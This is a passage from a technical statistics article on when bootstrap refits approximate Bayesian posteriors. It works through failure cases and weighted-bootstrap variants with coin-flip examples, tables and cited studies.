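When this failure occurs, the ratio of the two standard deviations does not approach 1 as the data grow. However, a ratio near 1 does not show that the model is correct. If the measurements came from a uniform distribution with variance 1, then $S$ and $H$ would both equal 1 and the two standard deviations would agree, even though the normal model would have the wrong shape. The ratio also does not reveal whether every row of a dataset has been copied ten times, because copying shrinks both standard deviations by the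 same factor.

### Too few informative data

If ten coin flips all land the same way, the bootstrap distribution has no spread. When all ten are tails, every refit estimates the probability of heads, $\theta$, as exactly 0. Under the uniform prior, the posterior is Beta(1,11), with density $11(1-\theta)^{10}$ and mean 0.083. Its 95% upper limit solves $(1-\theta)^{11} = 0.05$, which gives $\theta = 0.24$.

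Here the bootstrap fails both as a substitute for the posterior and as an estimate of the sampling distribution. Treated as a posterior, it would imply certainty that the coin never lands heads, although a coin with $\theta_0 = 0.2$ produces ten tails 11% of the time. Its standard deviation is 0, while the true sampling standard deviation for that coin is 0.126.

The posterior avoids this only because of the prior, and with so few data the choice of prior matters. Replacing the uniform prior with Beta(½,½), another common weak prior, lowers the 95% upper limit from 0.24 to 0.17.

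If the refits have no spread, or take only a handful of distinct values, that is a warning sign that the bootstrap distribution may not match the posterior. This can happen even in large datasets, because it depends on how many observations bear on the parameter. With one head in 1,000 flips, 37% of the resamples contain no heads.

### A strong prior

The theorem applies as the data grow and the prior stays fixed, but a strong prior can take a lot of data to overcome. The Beta(50,50) prior is equivalent to 100 earlier flips, half of them heads. After 700 heads in 1,000 new flips, the posterior standard deviation is 0.0140, already close to the bootstrap's 0.0145. But the posterior mean is 0.682, more than one standard deviation below the bootstrap's centre of 0.7.

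The centres take longer to agree because the gap between them has to become small relative to the spread, which is also shrinking. When 70% of the flips are heads, the gap is $20/(n+100)$, which falls like $1/n$, while the spread falls like $1/\sqrt n$. After 100,000 flips the gap is about 0.14 standard deviations. For priors that act like $a$ extra observations, Hjort gives the general condition that the posterior becomes centred on the estimate from the data alone if $a/\sqrt n$ approaches zero. It is not enough for $a$ to be small compared with $n$.

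The two calculations can both be correct even though they disagree. The bootstrap correctly describes how much an estimate made without the prior would vary. The posterior is the better guide to the coin if the prior rests on good evidence, such as tests of other coins from the same mint. If the prior is mistaken, the posterior is misleading. For a coin with $\theta_0 = 0.7$, the 95% credible interval from this prior and 1,000 flips contains $\theta_0$ only about 76% of the time.

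When the posterior centre is far from $\hat\theta$ relative to the spread of either distribution, the prior is probably strong. If recomputing the posterior with a weaker prior closes the gap, that confirms it.

### Directions that the data do not determine

In the model $y = a + b + \text{noise}$, as in a regression with two identical inputs, the data determine only the sum $a + b$, so $H$ has no inverse and the theorem does not apply. Infinitely many pairs $(a,b)$ fit equally well, and the refits depend on which pair the optimiser returns. A common choice is the minimum-norm solution, which has the smallest $a^2 + b^2$. This solution always has $a = b$, so $a - b = 0$ in every refit.

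The posterior behaves differently. Suppose $a$ and $b$ have independent standard normal priors, the noise has variance 1, and there are 100 data points.

| Standard deviation of | Prior | Posterior | Bootstrap, minimum-norm refits |
|---|---|---|---|
| $a+b$ | 1.414 | 0.100 | 0.100 |
| $a-b$ | 1.414 | 1.414 | 0 |
| $a$ alone | 1 | 0.709 | 0.050 |

The two methods agree on the sum, but the posterior for the difference keeps the prior's full spread, while the bootstrap distribution for it has no spread. More data would shrink the bootstrap's standard deviation for $a$ towards zero, but the posterior's could never fall below 0.707.

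Whether this matters depends on what the distribution is used for. Predictions of $y$ depend only on the sum, so either distribution will do. Wang and Holmes (2024), in *On Uncertainty Quantification for Near-Bayes Optimal Algorithms*, similarly note that when a model has more parameters than the data can determine, prediction does not require distinguishing between parameter values with the same likelihood. They suggest measuring distances between parameters in a way that ignores such differences.

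The bootstrap is misleading if someone wants to know $a$ itself, or to predict a new situation in which $a$ acts without $b$, because its zero spread comes from the optimiser's rule for breaking ties. The posterior's spread reasonably describes ignorance, but all its information about the difference between $a$ and $b$ comes from the prior.

The bootstrap distribution depends on the fitting procedure. In this model, the gradients with respect to $a$ and $b$ are identical, so gradient descent changes both by the same amount at each step and never alters $a - b$. If every refit starts from a fresh random draw from the prior, the refits reproduce the prior's spread of 1.414 in $a - b$. Sensitivity to the starting point is a useful sign that the data constrain some direction weakly or not at all, as are eigenvalues of $H$ at or near zero and a posterior that is as wide as its prior in some direction.

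### Parameters on a boundary

In *A Simple Counterexample to the Bootstrap*, Andrews (1997) considers normal data with variance 1 and a true mean that cannot be negative. The maximum-likelihood estimate is the sample mean $\bar x$ when that is positive, and zero otherwise. If the true mean is exactly zero, half of all fresh datasets give an estimate of zero, and the other half give estimates spread over the positive numbers.

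The bootstrap does not reproduce the correct share of estimates at zero, which is 50%. With 100 data points, about 16% of the refits equal zero when $\bar x = 0.1$, one standard error above zero, and about 84% do when $\bar x = -0.1$. A larger dataset does not help, because $\bar x$ remains about as likely to fall one standard error above or below zero. Across datasets, the share of refits at zero is equally likely to be anything between 0% and 100%.

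An incorrect bootstrap distribution can produce intervals with too much coverage rather than too little. Andrews found that two kinds of bootstrap percentile interval cover a true mean of zero more often than they should. The simplest 95% interval excludes zero only when its lower end is positive, which happens 2.5% of the time, so its coverage is 97.5%.

With a flat prior on the non-negative numbers, the posterior here is a normal curve cut off at zero. Its central 95% credible interval leaves out the lowest 2.5% of the distribution, so it always starts above zero and never covers a true mean of exactly zero. An interval from zero to the posterior's 95th percentile always covers it. The posterior is a sound description of belief for someone who thinks the mean is positive but may be tiny. Someone who thinks the mean may be exactly zero, for example because there may be no effect, needs a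 prior that gives zero itself some probability.

The boundary can also depend on the data, as when the unknown parameter is the upper limit $\theta$ of a uniform distribution starting at 0. The maximum-likelihood estimate is the largest observation. *Bootstrap Methods in Econometrics* (2018) gives the sample maximum as another case where the bootstrap fails however large the sample. About 63% of resamples include the largest observation and so give exactly the original estimate. The rest give smaller values, which are impossible for $\theta$ because it cannot be smaller than any observation. The entire posterior therefore lies above the estimate. With 100 observations, a flat prior and a largest value of 1, 95% of the posterior lies between 1 and 1.031. The bootstrap distribution is also narrow, but it lies at or below the estimate.

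In these cases the refits are visibly far from normal, and *Bootstrap Diagnostic Tests* (Cavaliere, Fanelli and Georgiev, 2025) turns that into a formal check. The test standardises the refits and measures the largest gap between their cumulative distribution and that of a normal distribution. The gap shrinks towards zero when the usual large-sample theory holds, but not at a boundary, with infinite-variance data, or in several other failures. The test uses few refits relative to the sample size, so its result becomes independent of the data when nothing is wrong, and running it first does not distort the later analysis. It would not catch the wrong-variance example above, because the refits there are normal with the correct spread and the error is in the posterior.

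### As many parameters as data points

In the theorem, the number of parameters $d$ stays fixed as $n$ grows. El Karoui and Purdom (2016), in *Can we trust the bootstrap in high-dimension?*, studied linear regression when $d$ is instead a sizeable fraction of $n$. They tested the bootstrap on an easy problem, constructing a confidence interval for a single coefficient in a correct linear model with independent errors and no outliers.

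They tested the pairs bootstrap, Efron's original method, which draws whole data points, and the residual bootstrap, which keeps the inputs fixed and makes new outputs by adding randomly drawn residuals to the fitted values. With 500 data points, the residual bootstrap's 95% intervals were too narrow and missed the true coefficient 10% to 15% of the time at $d/n = 0.3$ and about 20% of the time at $d/n = 0.5$. The pairs bootstrap's intervals were about 80% wider than necessary at $d/n = 0.5$, so they almost never missed. For some less regular input distributions, they were up to 3.5 times as wide as the correct interval.

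The residual bootstrap fails because a regression with many coefficients fits part of the noise, which reduces the variance of the residuals to about $\sigma^2(1 - d/n)$, where $\sigma^2$ is the true error variance. The pairs bootstrap fails because a typical resample contains only about 63% of the distinct data points. With 250 coefficients and 500 points, each refit must estimate all the coefficients from about 316 distinct points, a much harder problem than the original. Once $d/n$ exceeds 0.63, the refits usually have no unique solution.

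The table shows each method's variance for one coefficient as a multiple of the true variance, for least squares with independent normal inputs and large $n$. The bootstrap and jackknife values follow from El Karoui and Purdom's formulas. The sandwich covariance is too small because $S$ uses the shrunken residuals.

| Method | $d/n = 0.3$ | $d/n = 0.5$ |
|---|---|---|
| Residual bootstrap | 0.7 | 0.5 |
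| Sandwich covariance | 0.7 | 0.5 |
| Pairs bootstrap | 1.3 | 2.9 |
| Ordinary jackknife | 1.4 | 2.0 |
| Posterior, flat prior, normal errors of known variance | 1.0 | 1.0 |

The posterior in the last row has exactly the sampling covariance of the coefficients for the given inputs, for any $d/n$ below 1 and without a large-sample approximation. The bootstrap therefore misestimates both the sampling distribution and the posterior in this setting. The linear formula and full refitting err in opposite directions, so a large gap between them is a sign of this problem, as is a high $d/n$. A histogram of refits can look normal and still have the wrong variance.

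Penalised regression changes the direction of the error. Clarté, Vandenbroucque and colleagues (2024), in *Analysis of Bootstrap and Subsampling in High-dimensional Regularized Regression*, calculated the bootstrap and posterior variances for ridge regression as $n$ and $d$ grow together. The posterior used the true distribution of the coefficients as its prior, so it is the best available description of the uncertainty. When there were many data points per coefficient, all the variances agreed. When there were few, and the penalty was set to the value that predicts best, resampling gave a smaller variance than the posterior. This resembles the $a + b$ example. Where the data carry little information, the penalty pulls every refit towards the same value, while the posterior stays wide.

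Clarté and colleagues found that the bootstrap gave wrong variances when there were more coefficients than data points, even with the best penalty. The residual bootstrap fails worst when the penalty is very small, because the model then fits the data almost perfectly and the residuals to resample are close to zero.

Resampling a penalised fit also shifts its centre. *A New Perspective on High Dimensional Confidence Intervals* (2025) shows this for a single coefficient. Ridge regression multiplies the coefficient, on average, by $s/(s+\lambda)$, where $s$ is the average squared input and $\lambda$ is the penalty strength. Resampling makes $s$ vary. If $s = \lambda = 1$ in the original data, the factor is 0.5. If the resampled $s$ is 0.5 half the time and 1.5 the other half, the factor is 0.333 or 0.6, which averages 0.467. The bootstrap therefore shrinks the coefficient more than the original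 fit did.

Several corrections exist, but they require more knowledge about the data than the ordinary bootstrap does. For least squares, dividing each residual by $\sqrt{1-q_i}$, where $q_i$ is the point's leverage, corrects the residual bootstrap. For the Huber loss, which is quadratic for small errors and linear for large ones, El Karoui and Purdom found that the standard correction of this kind did not help. They also corrected the pairs bootstrap by using less variable data weights, which brought the error rate at $d/n = 0.5$ to 5.7%. The right amount of variability depends on the distribution of the inputs, and a small mistake has a large effect. Changing their tuning constant from 0.92 to 0.95 made the variance about 30% too large.

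In *Diffusion Bootstrap for High-Dimensional Linear Models*, Liang and Ma (2026) train a diffusion model on the observed inputs and outputs together. This type of generative model learns to turn random noise into realistic data, so a bootstrap dataset drawn from it can contain $n$ distinct points instead of repeated copies. In simulations with 500 data points, this brought the variance close to its correct value when the inputs were independent of each other, and reduced the error for less regular inputs. Avoiding duplicates is not enough, because adding slight random smoothing to the ordinary pairs bootstrap did not remove the excess variance. The generative model has to learn the features of the data distribution that determine the regression's variance. Training it on the residuals alone also fails, because they are missing part of the noise.

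## Choosing the resampling weights and putting in a prior

Efron's bootstrap gives each data point a random whole-number weight. Other random weights also produce a distribution of refitted parameters, and some bring it closer to a posterior. These weights don't include prior knowledge, so the analyst has to add a prior separately, either as extra data or as a penalty on the parameters.

### Whole-number and continuous weights

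Whole-number weights work with any fitting program, because a resample is an ordinary dataset. But many of the weights are zero, so a resample of the coin flips, for example, may contain no tails. The refitted probability of heads is then exactly 1, and the log-odds are infinite.

Rubin (1981), in *The Bayesian Bootstrap*, replaced the counts with continuous weights.

1. Draw $n$ independent numbers from the exponential distribution with mean 1.
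2. Divide each number by the average of all $n$, so that the weights average 1.
3. Compute the quantity of interest from the weighted data.
4. Repeat with new weights and collect the results.

These weights, divided by $n$, follow a Dirichlet distribution that makes every way of splitting the total weight among the points equally likely. Each split is a candidate for the unknown distribution of the data. The prior is a Dirichlet process, a probability distribution over distributions, in the limit where its strength goes to zero and only the observed values have any weight.

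For the coin, the weighted share of heads is the sum of seven exponential weights divided by the sum of all ten, and this ratio has a Beta(7,3) distribution. Its mean is 0.7 and its standard deviation is 0.138, between the bootstrap's 0.145 and the uniform-prior posterior's 0.131. Its central 95% interval runs from 0.40 to 0.93, whereas the bootstrap's interval reached 1. With exponential weights, the variance of any weighted average is $n/(n+1)$ times the bootstrap variance, so the two methods differ little in large samples. Exponential weights are about twice as skewed as bootstrap counts, which accounts for the difference in skewness that Hjort found.

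Every weight is positive, so each refit uses every data point. A logistic regression that has a solution on the original data therefore has one in every refit, although weights close to zero can make some refits unstable.

Continuous weights still give zero probability to values missing from the data. After ten heads in ten flips, every set of weights puts the share of heads at exactly 1, as in Efron's bootstrap. Rubin warned that both methods rest on "somewhat peculiar model assumptions" and that users should check whether those assumptions are reasonable.

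### Weighted likelihoods and first-order correctness

Newton extended Rubin's method to parametric models in *The weighted likelihood bootstrap and an algorithm for prepivoting* (1991) and published the extension with Adrian Raftery in 1994.

1. Draw Dirichlet weights, scaled to average 1.
2. Find the parameters that maximise the weighted likelihood $\prod p(x_i \mid \theta)^{w_i}$.
3. Repeat with new weights and collect the maximisers.

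The usual way to sample a posterior is Markov chain Monte Carlo, which moves through the parameter space in small steps and produces correlated draws. The weighted likelihood bootstrap needs only an optimiser, and its draws are independent, so different computers can produce them at the same time.

Newton proved that the method is first-order correct when the model is correct. Let $\tilde\theta$ be a draw from the method and $\theta$ a draw from the posterior. First-order correctness means that, given the data, $\sqrt n(\tilde\theta - \hat\theta)$ and $\sqrt n(\theta - \hat\theta)$ approach the same limiting distribution as $n$ grows. The factor $\sqrt n$ keeps both distributions from collapsing to a point, so the comparison is on the scale of the posterior's spread.

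First-order correctness allows differences that become small on that scale, including the effect of a fixed prior. For seven heads in ten flips, the means of Beta(7,3) and the uniform-prior posterior, Beta(8,4), are 0.24 standard deviations apart. For 700 heads in 1,000 flips, the gap is 0.028 standard deviations. First-order correctness guarantees that the gap vanishes as the number of flips grows, but not that it is small at ten flips.

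In some models, the draws match the posterior under an identifiable prior, which Newton's thesis calls the "effective prior". Beta(7,3) is the coin's posterior under a prior proportional to $1/(\theta(1-\theta))$. This prior is improper (its integral is infinite) and strongly favours values near 0 and 1. It is also the square of the Jeffreys prior, a standard weak prior that is Beta(½,½) for the coin. Lyddon, Holmes and Walker (2017), in *General Bayesian Updating and the Loss-Likelihood Bootstrap*, note that the squared Jeffreys prior gives a closer than first-order match under certain conditions.

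Pompe (2021), in *Introducing prior information in Weighted Likelihood Bootstrap with applications to model misspecification*, argues that the closer match is with the Jeffreys prior itself. The coin is a counterexample, because the Jeffreys prior gives a Beta(7.5,3.5) posterior, with mean 0.682 instead of 0.7. Relative to the spread, this gap shrinks only like $1/\sqrt n$, and a closer match should remove errors of that order. Pompe's proof appears to omit a term from the derivative of the prior, because the derivation treats the distribution of the data as fixed although it depends on $\theta$.

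### Any loss, and the scale of a loss-based posterior

The same procedure works for parameters that are not defined by a likelihood, such as a median or a classifier's boundary. Lyddon and colleagues call this version the loss-likelihood bootstrap.

1. Draw Dirichlet weights, scaled to average 1.
2. Find the parameters that minimise the weighted loss $\sum w_i l_i(\theta)$.
3. Repeat with new weights and collect the minimisers.

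In large samples, the draws have the sandwich covariance $H^{-1}SH^{-1}/n$, whether or not the loss corresponds to a correct model. In the earlier example of 100 measurements with true variance 4 and a model that assumes variance 1, their standard deviation is about 0.2, twice the posterior's. The weighted likelihood bootstrap gives the same 0.2, so it is not first-order correct for the posterior of a misspecified model. (Lyddon and colleagues also interpret the draws as an exact posterior under a much more flexible model.)

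The loss-likelihood bootstrap has no place for a prior. A loss-based posterior does, but it has an undetermined scale $w$:

$$p_w(\theta \mid \text{data}) \propto p(\theta)\exp\Big(-w\sum_{i=1}^n l_i(\theta)\Big).$$

A larger $w$ gives the data more weight and narrows the posterior. When $w = 1$ and the loss is a negative log-likelihood, the loss-based posterior is the ordinary Bayesian posterior. For other losses, Bayes' rule does not determine $w$. Lyddon and colleagues choose $w$ so that, in large samples, the loss-based posterior contains as much information as the loss-likelihood bootstrap.

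1. Fit the model once and compute $H$ and $S$ at the optimum.
2. Set $w = \mathrm{tr}(HS^{-1}H)/\mathrm{tr}(H)$, where tr adds up the diagonal entries of a matrix.
3. Sample from the loss-based posterior with this $w$ and the chosen prior.

Setting the scale requires no refits, because the formula uses only the bootstrap's limiting covariance. With one parameter, the formula reduces to $w = H/S$. In the measurement example, $w = 1/4$, which widens the posterior standard deviation from 0.1 to the correct 0.2. Multiplying a loss by 10 divides $w$ by 10, so the units of the loss no longer matter.

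A single number cannot correct several parameters that need different adjustments. Suppose a model estimates two means and assumes variance 1 for both, but the true variances are 4 and 0.25. The formula gives the average of the two precisions, $w = (0.25 + 4)/2 = 2.125$. With 100 measurements of each, both posterior standard deviations are 0.069, but the correct values are 0.2 and 0.05. The loss-likelihood bootstrap gets both approximately right.

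Lyddon and colleagues tested the scaled posterior on a linear classifier with a smoothed version of the loss that support vector machines use. On 100 simulated points, the scaled posterior closely resembled the loss-likelihood bootstrap. Across 100 random training and test splits of German credit data, which covered 1,000 customers and 24 input variables, both methods classified about as accurately as an ordinary support vector machine. Classification accuracy depends mainly on the centre of a distribution, so this result supports the methods' predictions but not the widths of their distributions. In smaller simulated datasets, the estimated $w$ was noisy and somewhat biased.

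### A prior as extra observations

Relative to the improper prior behind the Dirichlet weights, the uniform prior is equivalent to one extra head and one extra tail. If we add those two pseudo-observations to the ten flips and give all twelve exponential weights, the weighted share of heads is the sum of the eight heads' weights divided by the sum of all twelve. This share has a Beta(8,4) distribution, which is exactly the posterior under the uniform prior.

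For models where nobody can write down suitable pseudo-observations by hand, the posterior bootstrap simulates them. Pompe credits this version to Edwin Fong, Simon Lyddon and Chris Holmes and describes it as follows.

1. Choose $c$, the number of observations the prior is worth, and $T$, the number of pseudo-observations.
2. Draw $T$ parameter values from the prior, and simulate one data point from the model at each value.
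3. Give each real point an exponential weight with mean 1, and each pseudo-observation an exponential weight with mean $c/T$.
4. Find the parameters that minimise the weighted loss over all $n + T$ points.
5. Repeat with new pseudo-observations and weights.

This requires only simulating from the prior, not a formula for its density. However, the simulation adds randomness. For the coin with $c = T = 2$, a quarter of the refits include two pseudo-heads and another quarter include two pseudo-tails. The mean is still 0.667, but the standard deviation is 0.142 instead of 0.131.

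The choice of $T$ matters when the prior is strong and the data are few, although Pompe expects it to have little effect because $T$ does not appear in the leading correction for large samples. With the Beta(50,50) prior and the same ten flips, $c$ is 100 and the exact posterior has a standard deviation of 0.047. Resampling with $T = 100$ pseudo-flips gives a standard deviation of about 0.066. As $T$ increases, the pseudo-flips average out to the same contribution in every refit, and the standard deviation falls towards 0.014.

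Choosing $c$ is easy for standard pairs of priors and likelihoods such as the coin's, where the prior has a known effective sample size. Pompe gives no general rule for other models, because the right value depends on both the likelihood and the prior.

### A prior as a penalty

A simpler approach is to add the prior's logarithm to every refit:

$$\tilde\theta = \arg\min_\theta \sum_{i=1}^n w_i\, l_i(\theta) - w_0 \log p(\theta).$$

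1. Choose a prior density and a fixed number $w_0$.
2. Draw an exponential weight with mean 1 for each data point.
3. Minimise the penalised loss above.
4. Repeat with new data weights but the same $w_0$.

Most optimisers can handle such a penalty. Pompe shows that with $w_0 = 1$ and a correct model, the prior's leading effect in large samples is the same as in the exact posterior. This effect is mainly a shift in the distribution's centre.

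A fixed penalty leaves out the prior's contribution to the spread, because the data weights vary between refits but the penalty doesn't. With $n$ observations and a prior equivalent to $m$ more, the posterior variance is roughly proportional to $1/(n+m)$. The variance of the refits is roughly proportional to $n/(n+m)^2$, which is only $n/(n+m)$ times the posterior variance. The difference is negligible with 1,000 coin flips and a prior equivalent to two, but serious with ten flips and a prior equivalent to 100.

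Newton, Polson and Xu (2021), in *Weighted Bayesian bootstrap for scalable posterior distributions*, make the penalty random too.

1. Write the prior as a penalty, and choose its strength, for example by testing predictions on withheld data.
2. Draw an exponential weight for each data point and another one, $w_0$, for the penalty.
3. Minimise the penalised loss with these weights.
4. Repeat with new weights, including a new $w_0$.

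The table compares these methods for seven heads in ten flips and the Beta(50,50) prior.

| How the prior enters | Mean | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|
| Exact posterior, Beta(57,53) | 0.518 | 0.047 |
| 50 pseudo-heads and 50 pseudo-tails, all randomly weighted | 0.518 | 0.047 |
| 100 simulated pseudo-flips | 0.518 | 0.066 |
| Penalty with fixed weight 1 | 0.518 | 0.014 |
| Penalty with one exponential weight | 0.540 | 0.056 |

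The random penalty restores most of the spread, but it also moves the centre towards the data, because $w_0$ is occasionally small enough to almost remove the prior. With the uniform prior, neither penalty has any effect because the prior's log density is zero everywhere, so both methods return Beta(7,3) rather than Beta(8,4).

Newton and colleagues acknowledge that the prior behind their draws may differ from the one in the penalty. Their lasso example shows how large the difference can be. It uses a single observation $y = 2$ from a normal distribution with mean $\theta$ and variance 1, and the penalty $|\theta|$. The refit is exactly zero whenever $w_0$ is at least twice the weight on the observation, which happens in a third of draws. The prior that matches the penalty has a continuous density, so the exact posterior assigns no probability to $\theta = 0$. The draws average 0.90, while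 the exact posterior mean is 1.16.

When the penalty is a sum over coefficients, Newton and colleagues recommend a separate random weight for each one, so that a single large weight does not shrink all the coefficients together. Even separate weights cannot recover the prior's spread where the data are uninformative, as they are about $a - b$ in the model $y = a + b + \text{noise}$ with standard normal priors. A common penalty weight gives $a - b = 0$ in every refit, while separate weights spread $a - b$ roughly uniformly between $-(a+b)$ and $a+b$, so its spread depends on the estimated sum instead of the prior. Centring the penalty on a new draw from the prior in each refit would restore the prior standard deviation of $a - b$, which is 1.414.

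A misspecified model also changes how strong the penalty should be. If the model assumes variance 1 and the true variance is 4, it treats each measurement as four times as informative as it is. Pompe therefore sets $w_0 = S/H = 4$ to keep the prior's strength in proportion to the data's. In simulations with 200 measurements and true variances of 0.6, 1 and 2.8, the draws were closest to the correct model's posterior when $w_0$ equalled the true variance. With several parameters, each can have its own $w_0$.

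Penalties fail for some ordinary priors. If a prior density is infinite at zero and the likelihood there is finite, the optimum is zero regardless of the data. Pseudo-observations avoid this because they use draws from the prior instead of its density.

### Parameters with constraints

Some parameters must satisfy constraints, such as effects that must not decrease as the dose rises. Optimisers often handle constraints more easily than posterior samplers do, and Rosen and Xu (2026) take advantage of this in *Constrained Weighted Bayesian Bootstrap*.

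1. Draw Dirichlet weights, scaled to average 1.
2. Maximise the weighted log-likelihood plus the log prior over the allowed parameter values.
3. Repeat with new weights.

One test of the method used regressions with 30 coefficients that had to be non-negative and non-decreasing. The true coefficients included two stretches of equal values. Across 2,500 simulated datasets of ten sizes, the method's 95% intervals had the best worst-case coverage among the constrained methods and came closest to the coverage of an unconstrained posterior, whose intervals were much wider. Computing 250 draws for every dataset took 1,242 seconds, compared with 83,830 seconds for the slowest competitor. Moving unconstrained draws to the nearest allowed values took only 255 seconds but gave worse coverage.

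The supporting theorem covers correct models with equality constraints. Rosen and Xu suggest treating an inequality as an equality when the true value lies on the boundary. This does not solve the problem in Andrews's counterexample, where the estimate is zero in some refits and positive in others, because an equality constraint would force the estimate to zero in every refit.

Rosen and Xu also estimated the prices of 766 call options on a stock index. A call option is the right to buy at a set price, the strike price. To prevent risk-free profits, the option prices had to fall along a convex curve as the strike price rose, increase with the time to expiry, and lie between the market's buying and selling quotes. The method produced 1,000 draws in 494 seconds, and all of them satisfied the constraints. Two competing samplers took 6,775 and 60,865 seconds to produce 1,000 draws each, and none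 of their draws satisfied the constraints.

The computation works, but the spread of the draws is hard to interpret. Each option has one unknown price and one data point, the midpoint of its quotes. If the midpoints satisfied the constraints and the prior were flat, every refit would return the midpoints and the draws would have no spread. The spread therefore reflects conflict between the midpoints and the constraints or prior, and does not measure ordinary noise in the quotes. The log prior has the same weight in every refit, so it adds no spread of its own.

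### Surveys with unequal sampling

Surveys are often more likely to include some people or firms than others. If the probability of inclusion depends on the outcome, an unweighted regression can be biased. Weighting each observation by one divided by that probability, its design weight, corrects the bias. Statisticians applied Bayesian-bootstrap reasoning to surveys as early as 1968, according to Aitkin, whose *Applications of the Bayesian Bootstrap in Finite Population Inference* extends the method to regression in stratified and clustered samples.

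In *Coherent and robust Bayesian inference under informative sampling via sample-level weight models*, Morikawa, Kim and Chang (2026) combine the loss-likelihood bootstrap with design weights. The basic form of their method has three steps.

1. Draw Dirichlet weights, scaled to average 1.
2. Multiply each point's random weight by its design weight, and refit.
3. Repeat with new random weights and the same design weights.

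Extreme design weights make these estimates noisy, so Morikawa and colleagues also developed versions that smooth the weights' effect using the inputs and outcomes. They simulated 500 populations of 10,000 people, drew about 1,000 people from each, and estimated a regression slope whose true value was 1. The selection probabilities followed either a simple formula or a complicated nonlinear one. The table gives the coverage of the 95% intervals and the root mean squared error of the slope.

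| Method | Simple selection: coverage, error | Complicated selection: coverage, error |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary regression, no design weights | 75%, 0.054 | 0%, 0.308 |
| Bootstrap with design weights | 91%, 0.059 | 86%, 0.069 |
| Same, smoothed with a simple formula | 94%, 0.034 | 70%, 0.432 |
| Same, smoothed with a flexible regression | 95%, 0.033 | 94%, 0.024 |

In theory, a wrong smoothing formula makes the estimates less precise but leaves large-sample coverage correct. The 70% coverage shows that this can fail with about 1,000 points, because the estimates were too unstable for the theory to apply. The design weights were also very uneven under the complicated selection, so the effective sample size was only about 152.

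Morikawa and colleagues regressed log payroll on log employment for 142 Canadian employers, whose design weights ranged from 12 to 2,826. Ordinary regression gave a slope of 0.907. The bootstrap with design weights gave 0.932, with a standard deviation of 0.050, and flexible smoothing gave 0.961, with a standard deviation of 0.032. The smaller standard deviation may be a real gain in precision, but the public data lack the strata from which the survey drew its sample, so the method treated the employers as independent draws. For surveys that sample whole clusters, Morikawa and colleagues recommend one random weight per cluster.

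### Cost and choice

All the bootstrap methods here require an optimisation for each draw, unless a formula gives the best parameters. In *Generative Bayesian Hyperparameter Tuning*, Lopes, Polson and Sokolov (2025) instead train a generator, a function that takes any set of data weights and any penalty strength and returns approximately the best parameters. After training, each new draw requires only one evaluation of the function.

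The generator can learn from optima computed in advance or by directly minimising the weighted loss over many random weights. In a small ridge regression, learning from 50 optima gave an average squared error of 0.067, which fell to 0.029 with 800. Direct training gave 0.031 to 0.033 without precomputed optima. The generator saves computation but adds its own approximation error to that of the bootstrap.

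If the prior matters, a small known example such as the coin is a good test of how a method handles it. Reweighting the draws afterwards can also move them towards a chosen posterior, but a contributor to the *Discussion of the Paper by Newton and Raftery* thought it was tricky to judge when this is accurate.

| Method | What the draws approximate | What the chosen prior does | Cost per draw |
|---|---|---|---|
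| Efron's bootstrap | Sampling distribution of the estimate | No prior | One refit |
| Bayesian bootstrap | Posterior for a quantity such as a mean, using only observed data values | No chosen prior | One weighted calculation |
| Weighted likelihood bootstrap | The model's posterior, in large samples and if the model is correct | No chosen prior | One weighted refit |
| Loss-likelihood bootstrap | A distribution with the sandwich covariance, for any smooth loss | No chosen prior | One weighted refit |
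| Scaled loss-based posterior | A posterior with its overall width matched to the sandwich | Enters through Bayes' rule | Usually many sampler steps |
| Posterior bootstrap with pseudo-observations | A posterior with the chosen prior, adjusted for a wrong model | Shifts the centre and adds spread | One refit with $T$ extra points |
| Fixed penalty | The same, if the data outweigh the prior | Shifts the centre but adds no spread | One penalised refit |
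| Weighted Bayesian bootstrap | A posterior whose effective prior is usually unknown | Shifts the centre and adds some spread | One penalised refit |

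## Correcting bootstrap draws to match a chosen posterior

Adding the prior to each refit as a penalty usually gives only an approximate posterior. Alternatively, one can refit without a prior and then weight the refits so that together they follow the posterior. The match becomes exact as the number of refits grows, provided refitting can produce parameter values everywhere the posterior has probability.

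### Importance weighting

Importance weighting uses draws from one distribution to calculate averages under another. If a region contains twice as many draws as it should, each draw there counts half. In general, a draw $\theta_i$ from a density $g$ gets the weight $r_i = p(\theta_i)/g(\theta_i)$, where $p$ is the density we want. The average of any quantity $t(\theta)$ under $p$ is then approximately

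$$\frac{\sum_i r_i\, t(\theta_i)}{\sum_i r_i}.$$

Dividing by the total weight cancels any constant factor in $p$, so the posterior's normalizing constant, which is often hard to compute, isn't needed. Resampling the weighted draws with probabilities proportional to their weights produces an unweighted sample. *On computational tools for Bayesian data analysis* (2010) calls this step sampling importance resampling.

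For seven heads in ten flips and a uniform prior, a refit's weight is the probability of seven heads at the refitted parameter value, divided by the probability that resampling produces that value. The table omits refits below 0.5, which are rare.

| Refit | Probability of this refit | Probability of seven heads if $\theta$ equals the refit | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.103 | 0.117 | 1.14 |
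| 0.6 | 0.200 | 0.215 | 1.07 |
| 0.7 | 0.267 | 0.267 | 1.00 |
| 0.8 | 0.233 | 0.201 | 0.86 |
| 0.9 | 0.121 | 0.057 | 0.47 |
| 1.0 | 0.028 | 0 | 0 |

Refits that put the probability of heads at 1 get zero weight, because a coin that always lands heads cannot produce three tails. Weighting changes the mean from 0.700 to 0.667 and the standard deviation from 0.145 to 0.131, and the new values match the exact posterior to three decimal places. The weighted refits still take only the values 0.1, 0.2, ..., 0.9.

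### Efron's conversion factor

*Bayesian Inference and the Parametric Bootstrap* (Efron, 2012) applies importance weights to parameter estimates refit to simulated datasets. The parametric bootstrap draws these datasets from the fitted model instead of from the observed data points.

1. Fit the model to the data to get $\hat\theta$.
2. Simulate a dataset of the original size from the model at $\hat\theta$, and refit the model to get $\theta_i$.
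3. Repeat the second step many times.
4. Weight each refit by $\pi(\theta_i)R(\theta_i)$, the prior density times a conversion factor.

The conversion factor is

$$R(\theta) = \frac{f_\theta(\hat\theta)}{f_{\hat\theta}(\theta)},$$

where $f_\theta$ is the density of the estimate over datasets from a source with parameter $\theta$. The numerator is the likelihood of $\theta$ given the observed estimate. The denominator is the bootstrap density, which measures how often refits land near $\theta$. For the coin, the parametric bootstrap is the same as Efron's original bootstrap, and $R$ gives the weights in the table.

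Holmes and Walker (2023), in *Statistical inference with exchangeability and martingales*, object to treating the unweighted refits as a posterior because the refits describe the estimator, not the true parameter. The weighted refits estimate a posterior that follows from Bayes' rule.

The conversion factor has a convenient form in exponential families, which include the normal, binomial, Poisson and gamma distributions. In these families, a few summary statistics contain all the data's information about the parameters. Let $\theta$ be their expected value and $\hat\theta$ their observed value. The deviance between two members of the family is twice the Kullback-Leibler divergence:

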